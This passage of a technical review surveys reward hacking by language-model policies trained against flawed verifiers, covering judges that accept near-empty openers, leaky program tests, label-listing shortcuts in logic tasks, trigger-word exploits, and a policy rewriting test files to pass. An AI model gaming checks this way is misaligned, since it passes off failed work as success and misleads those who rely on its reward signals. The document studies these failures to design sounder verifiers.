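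Ray also built a deliberately faulty checker that took the first number it found as the answer. It accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced that to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison reduced it to zero. The requirement worked so well because it changed which number the checker read. A format bonus cannot do that because it changes the reward without changing the checker's verdict.

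None of these audits reports how long the accepted wrong responses were. A near miss might come from a long calculation with a rounding error or from a quick estimate. Answer-matching rules check only the final answer, so they score a bare guess the same way as a worked solution, and a guess that passes earns nearly the whole brevity bonus.

Guesses seldom succeed when any number could be the answer, but a random guess on a multiple-choice question with four options is right 25% of the time. Suppose honest attempts at a hard multiple-choice question succeed 30% of the time and score 0.2 for brevity, guesses score 1 for brevity, and α is 0.3. Without a bonus, honest attempts earn 0.30 on average and guesses earn 0.25. With a gated bonus, guesses earn slightly more than honest attempts (0.325 versus 0.318). With an added bonus, they earn much more (0.55 versus 0.36). The verifier makes no error,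 since the guesses it accepts are correct, but the brevity bonus still trains the policy to stop reasoning.

### Model judges

Model judges accept some responses that contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues gave judges ten such responses, each consisting of a blank space, a punctuation mark or a few words that would normally introduce a solution. The judges also saw the question and the reference answer. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these responses across five datasets.

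| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained for this task | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

All of these judges are now old, and newer ones may do better. The averages also understate the risk, since a policy needs only one wrong response that the judge accepts. On AIME competition problems, General-Verifier accepted one opener 87.0% of the time and a blank space 50.5% of the time, but it accepted each of the other eight responses at most 5.7% of the time.

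A judge can agree well with people on ordinary answers and still have this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88 for agreement with human judgements, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Using a larger judge doesn't reliably help either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good agreement with fairly low false positive rates, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted empty responses more often.

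The prompt can matter more than the choice of model. When Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-72B the response and the reference answer without the question, its average false positive rate on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the 7-billion-parameter model to reason before judging, and taking the majority vote of five verdicts, raised its false positive rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

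Huang and colleagues found Qwen2.5-72B much more robust. It accepted 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer only 1.2% of the time on average. This may be because their usual prompt for judges without special training omitted the question and told the judge to reject nonsense.

Judges also make mistakes on ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues used them as a second check on answers that math-verify had rejected. On average, 16% to 34% of the extra answers that general-purpose judges with up to 7 billion parameters accepted were wrong. On one mathematics dataset, adding a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to math-verify raised recall from 0.877 to 0.903 but lowered precision from 0.988 to 0.954, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 4.6%.

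Near-empty responses earn almost the full brevity bonus, but they usually miss the format bonus because they lack the required tags or boxed answer. Suppose a judge accepts both a correct 2,000-token response in the required format and a 30-token opener without it. Brevity is measured against a limit of 4,000 tokens, and each gated bonus has a weight of 0.3.

| Gated bonus | Correct response | Near-empty opener |
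|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brevity | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| Format | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.45 | 1.30 |

Some exploits of model judges are long and well formatted. Huang and colleagues found that a policy trained against one of their judges learned to submit either a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text. A brevity bonus would favour the symbol and discourage the long text. The effect of a format bonus is less clear, because the judge's prompt contained only the answer extracted from the response. A policy could put a meaningless symbol where the format required an answer and still earn the bonus, and the rest of the response could be long.

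Empty outputs seem to be common among the exploits that policies find. Gupta and Joshi cite *AdvJudge-Zero*, in which Li, Wu and Liu found that 88% of one judge's false positives during training were empty outputs.

### Program tests and logic checkers

The wrong programs that pass ordinary tests look much more like genuine attempts at the task. Zhang studied MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and added about a hundred tests per task. Before training, 15.30% of the samples that passed the original tests failed the added ones.

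Some of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were not wrong, because some of those tests were faulty or used inputs that the task did not allow. In the audit mentioned earlier, 47.57% of the programs that failed the extra tests were wrong. The interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster in a few tasks. With two other model families, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%.

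In the two model families for which Zhang reports the difference, programs that passed only the original tests were on average 24 to 29 tokens longer than those that passed both sets. Under Zhang's limit of 640 tokens, the extra length lowers the brevity score by about 0.04. With α = 0.3, a gated brevity bonus would give such a program about 0.01 less than a correct one. GRPO would magnify this small advantage for correct programs in groups where the verifier accepts every response.

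But the average may not hold within a group. If wrong programs pass more often on tasks that need longer solutions, those that pass could be longer overall without being longer than correct solutions to the same task. A format bonus would make little difference either way, since a program has to run to pass.

Other program exploits are likely to be short, since a program that returns stored answers for the few test inputs can be much shorter than one that solves the problem. Ray included such programs among 16 wrong solutions to four tasks, and a deliberately weak test harness accepted all 16. Zhang's scan for such tricks found none, so they may be uncommon in models of that size unless training favours them.

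Good formatting is also no evidence that structured data is correct. Ray tested a checker for tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to operate other software. A version that checked only for the required fields accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the tool's name reduced that to 374, and checking the values in the fields reduced it to 187. Many of these wrong calls would earn the full format bonus.

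Logic checkers can accept an answer that avoids the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether the output gave the right label to each train in the example. Some models listed the eastbound trains. Others wrote something that looked like a rule but named the individual cars of those trains. To detect both, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and ran the check again, since only a real rule still works after renaming.

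The table covers the 250 hardest tasks, except for the token counts, which are averages over all 1,000 tasks in the benchmark. The hacked share is calculated here from the reported accuracy and number of shortcuts.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Hacked share | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 0.8% | 9,400 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 35% | 13,100 |
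| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 24% | 4,900 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0% | 1,200 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 96% | 6,200 |

GPT-5 nano passed the checker on about three-quarters of these tasks but found a real rule for only 3% of them. Its outputs were valid logic programs 99% of the time, so almost all of its shortcuts must have had correct syntax, and a format bonus for valid syntax would not have discouraged them. A stricter format rule could forbid plain lists, but the disguised version might still satisfy it.

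The effect of a brevity bonus is harder to predict. Shortcuts were most common when models used many tokens, which suggests that models turned to them after a long search for a real rule. Responses with shortcuts may therefore currently be longer than responses with rules. But copying labels from the question takes no reasoning, so a policy trained with a brevity bonus could learn to skip the search and list the copied labels immediately.

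### Correct answers reached by invalid reasoning

The exploits described so far produce outputs that fail the task. But a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning is a false positive only if the designer also wants valid reasoning.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined such responses from a small model trained with rewards for correct final answers. Annotators judged that 152 of 403 correct answers (38%) rested on unsound reasoning. The most common fault was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero. Other responses generalised from a few cases, assumed something convenient that happened to be true, or contained errors that cancelled out. Some contained what the paper calls miracle steps, where the correct result appears suddenly after steps that do not lead to it.

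Stronger models also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. On 32 questions where all of the small model's correct answers had relied on unsound reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 did too. These questions were unusually prone to the problem, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

Some of the miracle steps may come from the model recalling memorized answers. The paper had the small model answer each question without showing any work and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for between 33% and 73% of questions, depending on the dataset. They included it for 83% of the questions on which the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of unsound reasoning. A single guess would be correct less often, but the result suggests that a policy could sometimes skip the reasoning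 and still receive the reward.

A brevity bonus would encourage unsound reasoning, because checking special cases and proving a general claim take tokens, and a verifier that checks only the final answer gives no credit for either. The paper does not compare the lengths of sound and unsound solutions, so the size of this incentive is unknown. A format bonus would not discourage unsound reasoning, because unsound solutions can have the same layout as sound ones.

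### Which errors each bonus is likely to favour

The table lists the errors that verifiers accept. An asterisk marks an inference, and the last two columns are entirely inferences because none of these audits included a bonus. "Favours" means that the bonus is larger for the error than for an honest answer.

| Verifier | Accepted error | Typical length | Required format met? | Brevity bonus | Format bonus |
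|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with a loose tolerance (Xin) | Number close to the right one | Not reported; short if estimated* | Usually* | Favours quick estimates | Neutral |
| Rule that searches the text (Ray) | Right value, not marked as the answer | Not reported | No | Unclear | Discourages |
| Judge that reads the response (Zhao and colleagues) | Near-empty response | Under 30 tokens | Usually not* | Favours | Discourages |
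| Judge that reads an extracted answer (Huang and colleagues) | Single symbol or meaningless text | One character or very long | Possibly* | Favours the symbol, discourages long text | Unclear |
| Ordinary program tests (Zhang) | Plausible program with a bug | 24–29 tokens longer than correct programs | Yes* | Slightly discourages | Neutral |
| Label checker (Helff and colleagues) | List of labels in place of a rule | Not reported; total token use often high | Yes, for valid syntax | Unclear; favours lists written without reasoning | Neutral |
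| Any check of the final answer only (*Curing "Miracle Steps"*) | Correct answer with invalid reasoning | Not reported | Usually* | Probably favours | Neutral |

The format bonus is less useful than the near-empty responses alone would suggest, because it clearly discourages only two of these errors, and one of those contains the right value. The brevity bonus is riskiest with model judges, because they accept very short responses often enough for a policy to find and repeat them. With ordinary program tests, the evidence gives little reason to expect a brevity bonus to favour wrong answers.

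### What a static audit can miss

Almost all of these rates come from a fixed set of responses, and they can change as the policy does.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. These tests did not involve reinforcement learning, and a verifier with a reference answer may reject more wrong answers.

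Deliberately searching for wrong answers that the verifier accepts also finds more of them than ordinary sampling does. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which Rajan looked for wrong patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. A single attempt found such a patch for 18.4% of the sampled tasks, and repeated attempts found one for 28.5%. Reinforcement learning also makes repeated attempts, and it makes the ones that pass more likely.

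A verifier can become more accurate on a fixed test and also easier to fool. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on labelled examples, which raised its average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But text placed before the answer then fooled it 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7%. The trained judge was the one that the policy learned to exploit with symbols and meaningless text.

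Static audits can still be informative when the policy's errors change little. In Zhang's runs, an audit of 16 samples per task before training predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward programs that failed the extra tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed those tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

A bonus makes prediction harder because it rewards the policy for changing the exploit. In the earlier example with both bonuses, the near-empty opener earned less than the correct response (1.30 versus 1.45) because the opener lacked the required format. Suppose the policy learns to put the opener inside the required tags, which lengthens it to 50 tokens, and the judge still accepts it. The opener then earns both bonuses, for a total reward of 1.60. The policy could therefore overcome the format bonus with 20 extra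 tokens, even though an audit that found only badly formatted exploits would have made that bonus look like a good defence.

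## Training runs with verifiers that accept some wrong answers

To test whether a policy will learn to exploit a verifier's errors, researchers train it against the flawed verifier and also score its responses with an oracle reward, a more trusted measure of correctness that is not used in training. If the training reward rises while the oracle reward stalls or falls, the policy is gaining reward from the verifier's mistakes.

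The table lists six sets of runs, five of them from papers already discussed. The sixth comes from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, in which Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request.

| Runs | Policy | Task | Length of training | Check on the reward | Length or format term in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
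| Egashira and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, OLMo3-7B | Sums of decimals | Up to 500 steps | Exact answer | None |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics problems | More than 450 steps | GPT-4o | None mentioned in the main text |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 30,000 general questions | One pass through the questions | Reading the outputs | None |
| Helff and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO | Rules about trains | About 500 steps | Test with renamed trains | None stated |
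| Arunkumar and colleagues | A 4-billion-parameter model | Explaining access decisions | 150 steps | Exact calculation | Penalty for exceeding a length limit |
| Zhang | Three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Short Python programs | 400 steps, then 800 in a follow-up | About 100 added tests per task | None |

None of the runs used a gated brevity bonus, so the results show the effect of flawed verdicts alone. Every statement below about adding a bonus is an inference.

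### Two trigger words with different results

Egashira and colleagues chose sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because a program can check them exactly. They then introduced one kind of error at a time. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

| Wrong answers the verifier accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, sampled as in training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
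| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Any within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any in a response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any in a response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered the policy's score by 3 to 6 points. When the verifier instead accepted wrong answers only in responses that contained "python", the policy lost nearly all of its ability, including what it had before training. The pattern held across three seeds and in a shorter experiment with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

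The two trigger words led to different results because the policy learned a different habit with each. With "Certainly", it put the word at the start and then did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. Learning stopped early because almost every response earned the full reward, whether or not its sum was right. With "python", the policy wrote something resembling Python code and put an arbitrary number in the answer box, and training favoured responses that failed the task.

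To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a pattern as the average oracle advantage of the responses that contain it. The conditional advantage is positive if those responses are right more often than the others in their groups. They then trained OLMo3-7B in about 60 separate runs, each with a different three-word phrase, and the verifier accepted any response that contained that run's phrase. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's responses. Four of the phrases show how the starting frequency and the conditional advantage combine.

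| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that occur with correct work spread even if they start out fairly rare, because training on correct answers also reinforces them, and the result is a plateau. A phrase that occurs with wrong answers can spread only through the verifier's errors. "Reason step by" was common enough to spread this way, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering it. "Let me verify" was about half as common and disappeared, leaving accuracy close to that of training with an exact checker.

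The starting frequency can also be zero in practice. When Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote "python" during training and learned almost normally.

### How often the trigger works, and what a bonus would add

The policy exploits a trigger less when the trigger works only some of the time. When the "python" trigger worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. The Qwen model's accuracy began to fall as before, then started to recover after about 100 steps. When the trigger worked 50% of the time, the policy did not exploit it and training was close to normal.

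Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that was too low. But Egashira and colleagues calculate that quantity from the oracle's verdicts, so it doesn't depend on how often the flawed verifier accepts the trigger. Comparing average rewards explains the result better. If responses with "python" are almost always wrong, they earn about 1.0, 0.8 or 0.5 on average, depending on how often the verifier accepts the trigger. An honest attempt by the fully trained Qwen model earns about 0.86, which is less than the fully reliable trigger earns but more than the other two.

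At the start of training, however, an honest attempt earned only about 0.2, so even the 50% trigger earned more. The policy must have learned to add before the trigger became common, which is another way a low starting frequency protects it.

A gated brevity bonus would change these rewards. Correct solutions settled at around 300 tokens, against a limit of 2,048, so they would score 0.85 for brevity. With α = 0.3, an honest attempt that succeeds 86% of the time would earn 1.08 on average, and a bare trigger that works 80% of the time would earn 1.04. If the sums needed 1,500 tokens of working, the honest attempt would earn only 0.92, less than the trigger. The bonus could therefore sustain an exploit that the Qwen model had started to unlearn.

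The effect on the "Certainly" plateau could be larger. Once every response contains the word, every verdict is 1 and GRPO has nothing left to reinforce. Correct arithmetic survives because it doesn't lower the reward, but with a brevity bonus it would. In a group of four where three responses work through the sum in 300 tokens and the fourth writes "Certainly" and guesses, the guess would receive an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, whatever the weight of the bonus. The bonus could therefore turn a verifier error that only stops learning into one that lowers accuracy.

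Another experiment suggests that a bonus might also help a policy find an exploit. Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept any wrong response whose length fell within a chosen interval. The policy had trouble hitting the interval, and the false positive rate stayed below 0.3 in most settings. It rose to about 0.5 in some runs, mainly with wide intervals. Intervals around 300 tokens were easier to hit because responses were already about that long. With an accept-or-reject reward, the policy gets no signal about which way to change its length until a response lands inside the interval. A brevity bonus rewards each step toward shorter responses, so it could lead the policy to a verifier weakness that affects only very short responses.

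### A format requirement combined with a trigger

Egashira and colleagues also combined trigger words with verifiers that wrongly rejected certain formats. In one version, a response in a rejected format earned no reward even if it contained the trigger. This amounts to a product reward, the flawed verdict multiplied by a format score of 0 or 1, although they designed the experiment to study false negatives rather than format rewards.

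The requirement made little difference when the rejected format was a common way of marking equations. The policies could include the trigger and avoid that notation, so they still reached the same plateaus or collapsed as before.

Rejecting English had a much larger effect on the "Certainly" trigger. Qwen switched to Chinese, which removed the English word from its responses, and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely. In a separate run with the same language rule and no trigger, OLMo had got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. A format requirement therefore seems to block an exploit only if the exploit is hard to carry out in the required format, and even then the program that checks the format may make errors. A gated format bonus would be weaker, because a badly formatted exploit would still earn the basic reward of 1.

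### Judges that rewarded empty answers

Huang and colleagues trained models with a verifier whose flaws they had not planted. As before, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge rechecked answers that math-verify had rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o served as the oracle and scored responses to 1,000 training questions.

With a general-purpose judge, the training reward stayed close to the oracle reward. With the version that Huang and colleagues had trained to be more accurate, the training reward rose sharply above the oracle reward at around step 450. The oracle reward and benchmark accuracy then fell steeply. Even the best checkpoint before the drop averaged only 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% with the general-purpose judge and 55.0% with math-verify alone. On a second mathematics dataset, replacing the general-purpose judge with the trained one lowered accuracy from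 58.7% to 55.5%.

In a static test, the general-purpose judge accepted 23.6% of answers that consisted of an empty symbol, and the trained judge accepted 29.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the general-purpose judge's weakness. The reward for exploiting it may also have been too small. On a problem that the policy solves 25% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.25 on average, while a symbol that this judge accepts 23.6% of the time earns 0.236. If a gated bonus with α = 0.5 gives honest attempts a brevity score of 0.2 and the symbol a score of 1, their average rewards rise to 0.28 and 0.35. The symbol would then be the better choice, at least on problems of that difficulty.

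The collapse in Zhao and colleagues' run was more complete. When they gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, it responded to 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and to another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these outputs as correct, though anyone reading them could see without an oracle that the policy had stopped answering. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, and the policy's KL divergence from its starting model rose sharply as its responses got shorter.

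The reward in that run was 1 if the judge accepted the response and 0 otherwise, and the training settings that Zhao and colleagues list include no bonus for length or format. A very short exploit can therefore come to dominate a policy's responses without a brevity bonus. The judge only needs to accept the exploit more often than it accepts genuine attempts to answer, and few policies could answer 90% of such questions correctly.

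With a judge this weak, a bonus would mostly speed up a collapse that happens anyway. A bonus would change the outcome most with judges that accept empty answers somewhat less often than honest attempts. Those judges may look safe in a run without a bonus.

Whether a run collapses also depends partly on chance. According to Gupta and Joshi's description of the *AdvJudge-Zero* experiments, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, and in most of these the policy settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps. A single stable run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

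### Shortcuts that rule-based checkers reward

Exploits of rule-based checkers can take longer to appear. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model on the train puzzles described earlier. One earned reward for labelling the trains correctly, and the other for producing a rule that still worked after the trains had been renamed.

The first model's training reward and its score on the renaming test rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the test score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 on a scale of 10. In the second run the gap stayed near zero. Since the runs differed only in the checker, the weaker checker must account for the shortcuts, though a single pair of runs is not enough to establish how reliably they emerge.

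A brevity bonus might delay discovery of this exploit by shortening the search for a rule, but it would favour the shortcut once the policy found it.

Arunkumar and colleagues studied an exploit that a brevity bonus would probably not affect. Their access-control policies allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and the model has to cite the features that explain the decision. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, a program can work out exactly which features matter. The exact reward accounts for both missing and irrelevant features.

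One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant features. The model learned to cite nearly every feature. On new policies, this verifier scored the model's explanations at 0.940, while their true score had dropped from 0.731 before training to 0.667. Models trained on the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

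In two runs, the number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6, while the explanations shortened from 65 words to 57 and from 68 to 58. The exact reward includes a penalty for exceeding a length limit, and the penalty probably applied here too, since each flawed verifier changed only one stage of that reward. It would have had no effect on this kind of padding, because a length term discourages an exploit only if the exploit adds to the length being measured.

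Another verifier checked only whether a response gave the right verdict, "allow" or "block". Almost every response did, so in 137 of 150 steps all the rewards in each group were equal and the policy learned nothing from them. Its true score drifted slightly, from 0.731 to 0.714. In steps like these, a gated bonus would supply the whole training signal. A brevity bonus would reward the policy for leaving out the explanation, which this verifier did not check.

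In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the first exploit lowered the true score every time. But the score was only 0.017 to 0.096 lower than with training on the exact reward, compared with 0.218 lower in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it.

### Leaky tests that did little damage

Zhang's experiment is the best evidence that a policy can train on a flawed verifier without learning to exploit it. Zhang fixed the main comparison and the criterion for harm before training. Each pair of runs used the same 250 tasks, random seeds and settings, but one run rewarded passing the original tests and the other rewarded passing the added ones.

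After 400 steps and five seeds per version, the original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the stricter tests. On 292 held-out tasks, which Zhang always scored with the added tests, the stricter training scored only 0.20 points higher. The upper confidence bound on this difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang set in advance as the threshold for meaningful harm. Both versions improved on the starting model, so the small gap does not mean that training failed in both.

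The extra training reward was thus mostly a measurement error, but this does not rule out damage on particular tasks. On 47 held-out tasks whose original tests were known to leak, the stricter training finished 1.60 points ahead. In a second model family it finished 1.39 points behind, and Zhang treats both results as exploratory.

Zhang also trained two of the model families for 800 steps, with three seeds for each version, to see whether the share of reward going to wrong programs would grow in a longer run. None of the 12 runs showed a clear increase. The test was sensitive enough to make this result convincing for one family, but for the other it would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time.

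Zhang interprets these results as selection without learning, meaning that the tests let through wrong programs that the starting model already writes, and training does not make the policy better at producing them. To test this, Zhang sampled programs from the models before training on 11 tasks or error patterns that persistently earned undeserved reward. Among the programs that passed the original tests, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common before training as after it in 9 of the 11. In the largest of these patterns, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different from one another, whereas a policy that had learned one trick would have repeated it.

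Training did have opportunities to reinforce wrong programs. In 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program failed the added tests, so wrong programs received all of the positive advantage. The errors did not spread, perhaps partly because each bug was specific to one task. In Li and colleagues' small multiplication model, wrong answers accepted on only one prompt also tended to become rarer at moderate learning rates.

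### What a bonus might change in programming runs

A brevity bonus would favor shorter programs on every task, so the policy could apply what it learned about writing them on one task to others.

In groups where some programs fail, the preference for short programs would be slight. Suppose three of eight programs pass, and all three are wrong, with lengths of 120, 150 and 180 tokens. With Zhang's limit of 640 tokens and α = 0.3, their advantages would range from 1.31 for the shortest to 1.27 for the longest, compared with 1.29 for each without a bonus. When all eight pass, the preference would be stronger because only the length bonus would make their rewards differ.

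The direction of the effect is uncertain. The wrong programs that passed were slightly longer on average than the correct ones, which suggests that the bonus would favour correct programs. But the bonus would also change what the policy writes. The three or so original tests per task rarely cover every unusual input, such as an empty list, and omitting the code that handles one makes a program shorter. A policy could learn to omit such code wherever the tests do not require it. That would be learning in Zhang's sense, and Zhang's results could not have shown it because they were obtained without a bonus.

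### Why the structure of errors matters more than their rate

These differences fit Gupta and Joshi's general conclusion from their 58 studies that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy in some setups. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger, like those in Zhang's tests, gradually lower accuracy or have a limited effect.

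Egashira and colleagues tested this claim directly. They changed the verifier that accepted answers close to the right one so that it accepted close answers on only one side, either too high or too low. The new verifier made strictly fewer errors on any given set of responses, yet the policy's accuracy ended lower, especially for OLMo. Their explanation is that one-sided errors taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate, whereas errors on both sides had left it aiming at the right answer.

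How often a particular exploit works still matters, as the "python" trigger showed at success rates of 50%, 80% and 100%. A low overall error rate is reassuring only if no single exploit works reliably.

The length of a run also affects the conclusion. Helff and colleagues saw a gap open at about step 250, and Huang and colleagues saw one at about step 450, so a 200-step trial would have missed the problem with either verifier. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges that scored responses against a rubric. Policies began exploiting six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

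The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and policies rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters. Several central results depend on one seed, or on a single pairing of policy and judge. Because the studies differ so much, Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of effects but not their size. Zhang's reassuring result comes from very small models, and a stronger policy might find exploits that those models could not. Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts from OLMo-3 32B on their benchmark, but 13 from OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained with the same setup but a longer reinforcement learning phase.

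A gated bonus leaves the verdict on every response unchanged, so the verifier's measured error rate on a fixed set stays the same, but it separates responses that used to earn equal rewards. Selection error, which Arunkumar and colleagues calculate before training, can measure this change. It is how often a verifier scores the worse of two responses higher, with a tie counting as half an error. The verifier that checked only "allow" or "block" had a selection error of 0.504, about the same as random choice. Selection error, the direction of the verifier's scoring bias (too high or too low), and how often its rewards are all equal together predicted which kind of failure each run would show, but not how large the damage would be.

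Suppose a verifier accepts both a correct response of 800 tokens and a wrong one of 100. The verdicts tie, which counts as half an error. With a gated brevity bonus, the wrong response scores higher, so the pair counts as a full error. If the wrong response were the longer one, the pair would count as no error. An audit that scores only the verdict would report half an error in both cases, so a designer who plans to use a bonus needs to calculate selection error from the complete reward.

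## Experiments and repairs for conditional rewards with a flawed verifier

No published experiment appears to vary both whether a bonus is gated and how often the verifier accepts wrong answers. In the closest one, Damani and colleagues trained a model with a product reward on a task where it could tamper with the verifier. Their method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), multiplies the verifier's verdict by a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a response is a demonstration rather than written by the policy.

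### A product reward when the policy can rewrite the tests

In the Countdown-Code task, a model must combine three or four integers to reach a target number. Each prompt contains an empty solution file and a complete test file. The model has to return both, leaving the tests unchanged. The training verifier runs the returned solution against the returned tests, so a model can pass by rewriting the tests. The oracle reward uses the original tests. Damani and colleagues define the hack rate as the average training reward minus the average oracle reward.

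They first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, then trained it with GRPO on 15,000 problems. One in ten of these demonstrations tampered with the tests, so the exploit was among the examples the discriminator was learning to recognise as demonstrations. The discriminator started as a second copy of the fine-tuned model and kept training alongside the policy. Its input was only the two returned files, without the reasoning that preceded them.

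Training on the flawed verdict alone led to a hack rate above 96%, whether the KL penalty had a weight of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. Damani and colleagues suggest that tampered files reuse many of the starting model's words and patterns, so a penalty calculated token by token stays small. With VARL the hack rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with the oracle reward. Training on the discriminator's score alone produced little hacking but hardly improved accuracy.

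The VARL policy began to hack at around step 30, but its hack rate then fell back to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues think that the discriminator started to classify tampered responses as the policy's once tampering became common. The formula for an ideal discriminator partly supports this explanation. Such a discriminator scores a type of response at ρ/(ρ + π), where ρ is that type's share of the demonstrations and π its share of the policy's responses. If 10% of demonstrations contain tampering, a tampered response would score 0.91 when 1% of the policy's responses contain it, 0.50 when 10% do and 0.17 when half do. But an ideal discriminator would stop favouring honest responses once tampering had fallen to 10%, so the formula does not explain a hack rate of 1%.

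Demonstrations with less tampering might have made the task easier. In a similar experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, only 1.2% of the demonstrations contained hacks, but after learning from them, two of six models began hacking within 100 steps. Filtering the demonstrations with the true reward removed the hacking that models had learned from them.

### Why the product worked and a gated bonus might not

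Damani and colleagues also tried adding the two scores instead of multiplying them. Multiplying worked much better on Countdown-Code, because a tampered response that the discriminator scores near zero loses nearly all its reward, whereas with addition it keeps the full point for passing. The choice made little difference in bug fixing, where small edits tend to both look human and preserve working code, so the two scores seldom conflict.

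The run with added scores comes closest to testing a gated bonus. As calculated earlier, an exploit that always passes earns the same under either formula, while honest attempts earn less under the gate. So a gated bonus would probably have done no better than addition on this task.

A larger bonus weight α could help in principle, but it would have to be very large when accuracy is low. Suppose the discriminator gives honest work a perfect score and the exploit zero. With a gated bonus, honest work then earns more reward on average than the exploit only if p(1 + α) is greater than 1, where p is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. This requires α to exceed 4 at the starting accuracy of 20% and 0.67 at 60%, whereas the product needs no such weight.

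VARL's success is weak evidence about brevity bonuses, because its reward was a product of scores and the second score could detect the exploit. A brevity score might favour the same exploit, since a test function that returns immediately is shorter than a real one. A discriminator can also end up rewarding length. When Damani and colleagues gave theirs complete stories to compare with human ones, it relied heavily on story length, and the policy's response lengths varied widely during training. They switched to short descriptions of plot, style and tone, which made training more stable.

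### Making the verdict harder to fool

Making the verifier accept fewer wrong answers helps with or without a bonus. One way to do this with a model judge is to train it on the responses that fool it. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on truncated solutions labelled as wrong, and that it then accepted content-free openers only about 0.1% of the time. No one trained a policy against that judge.

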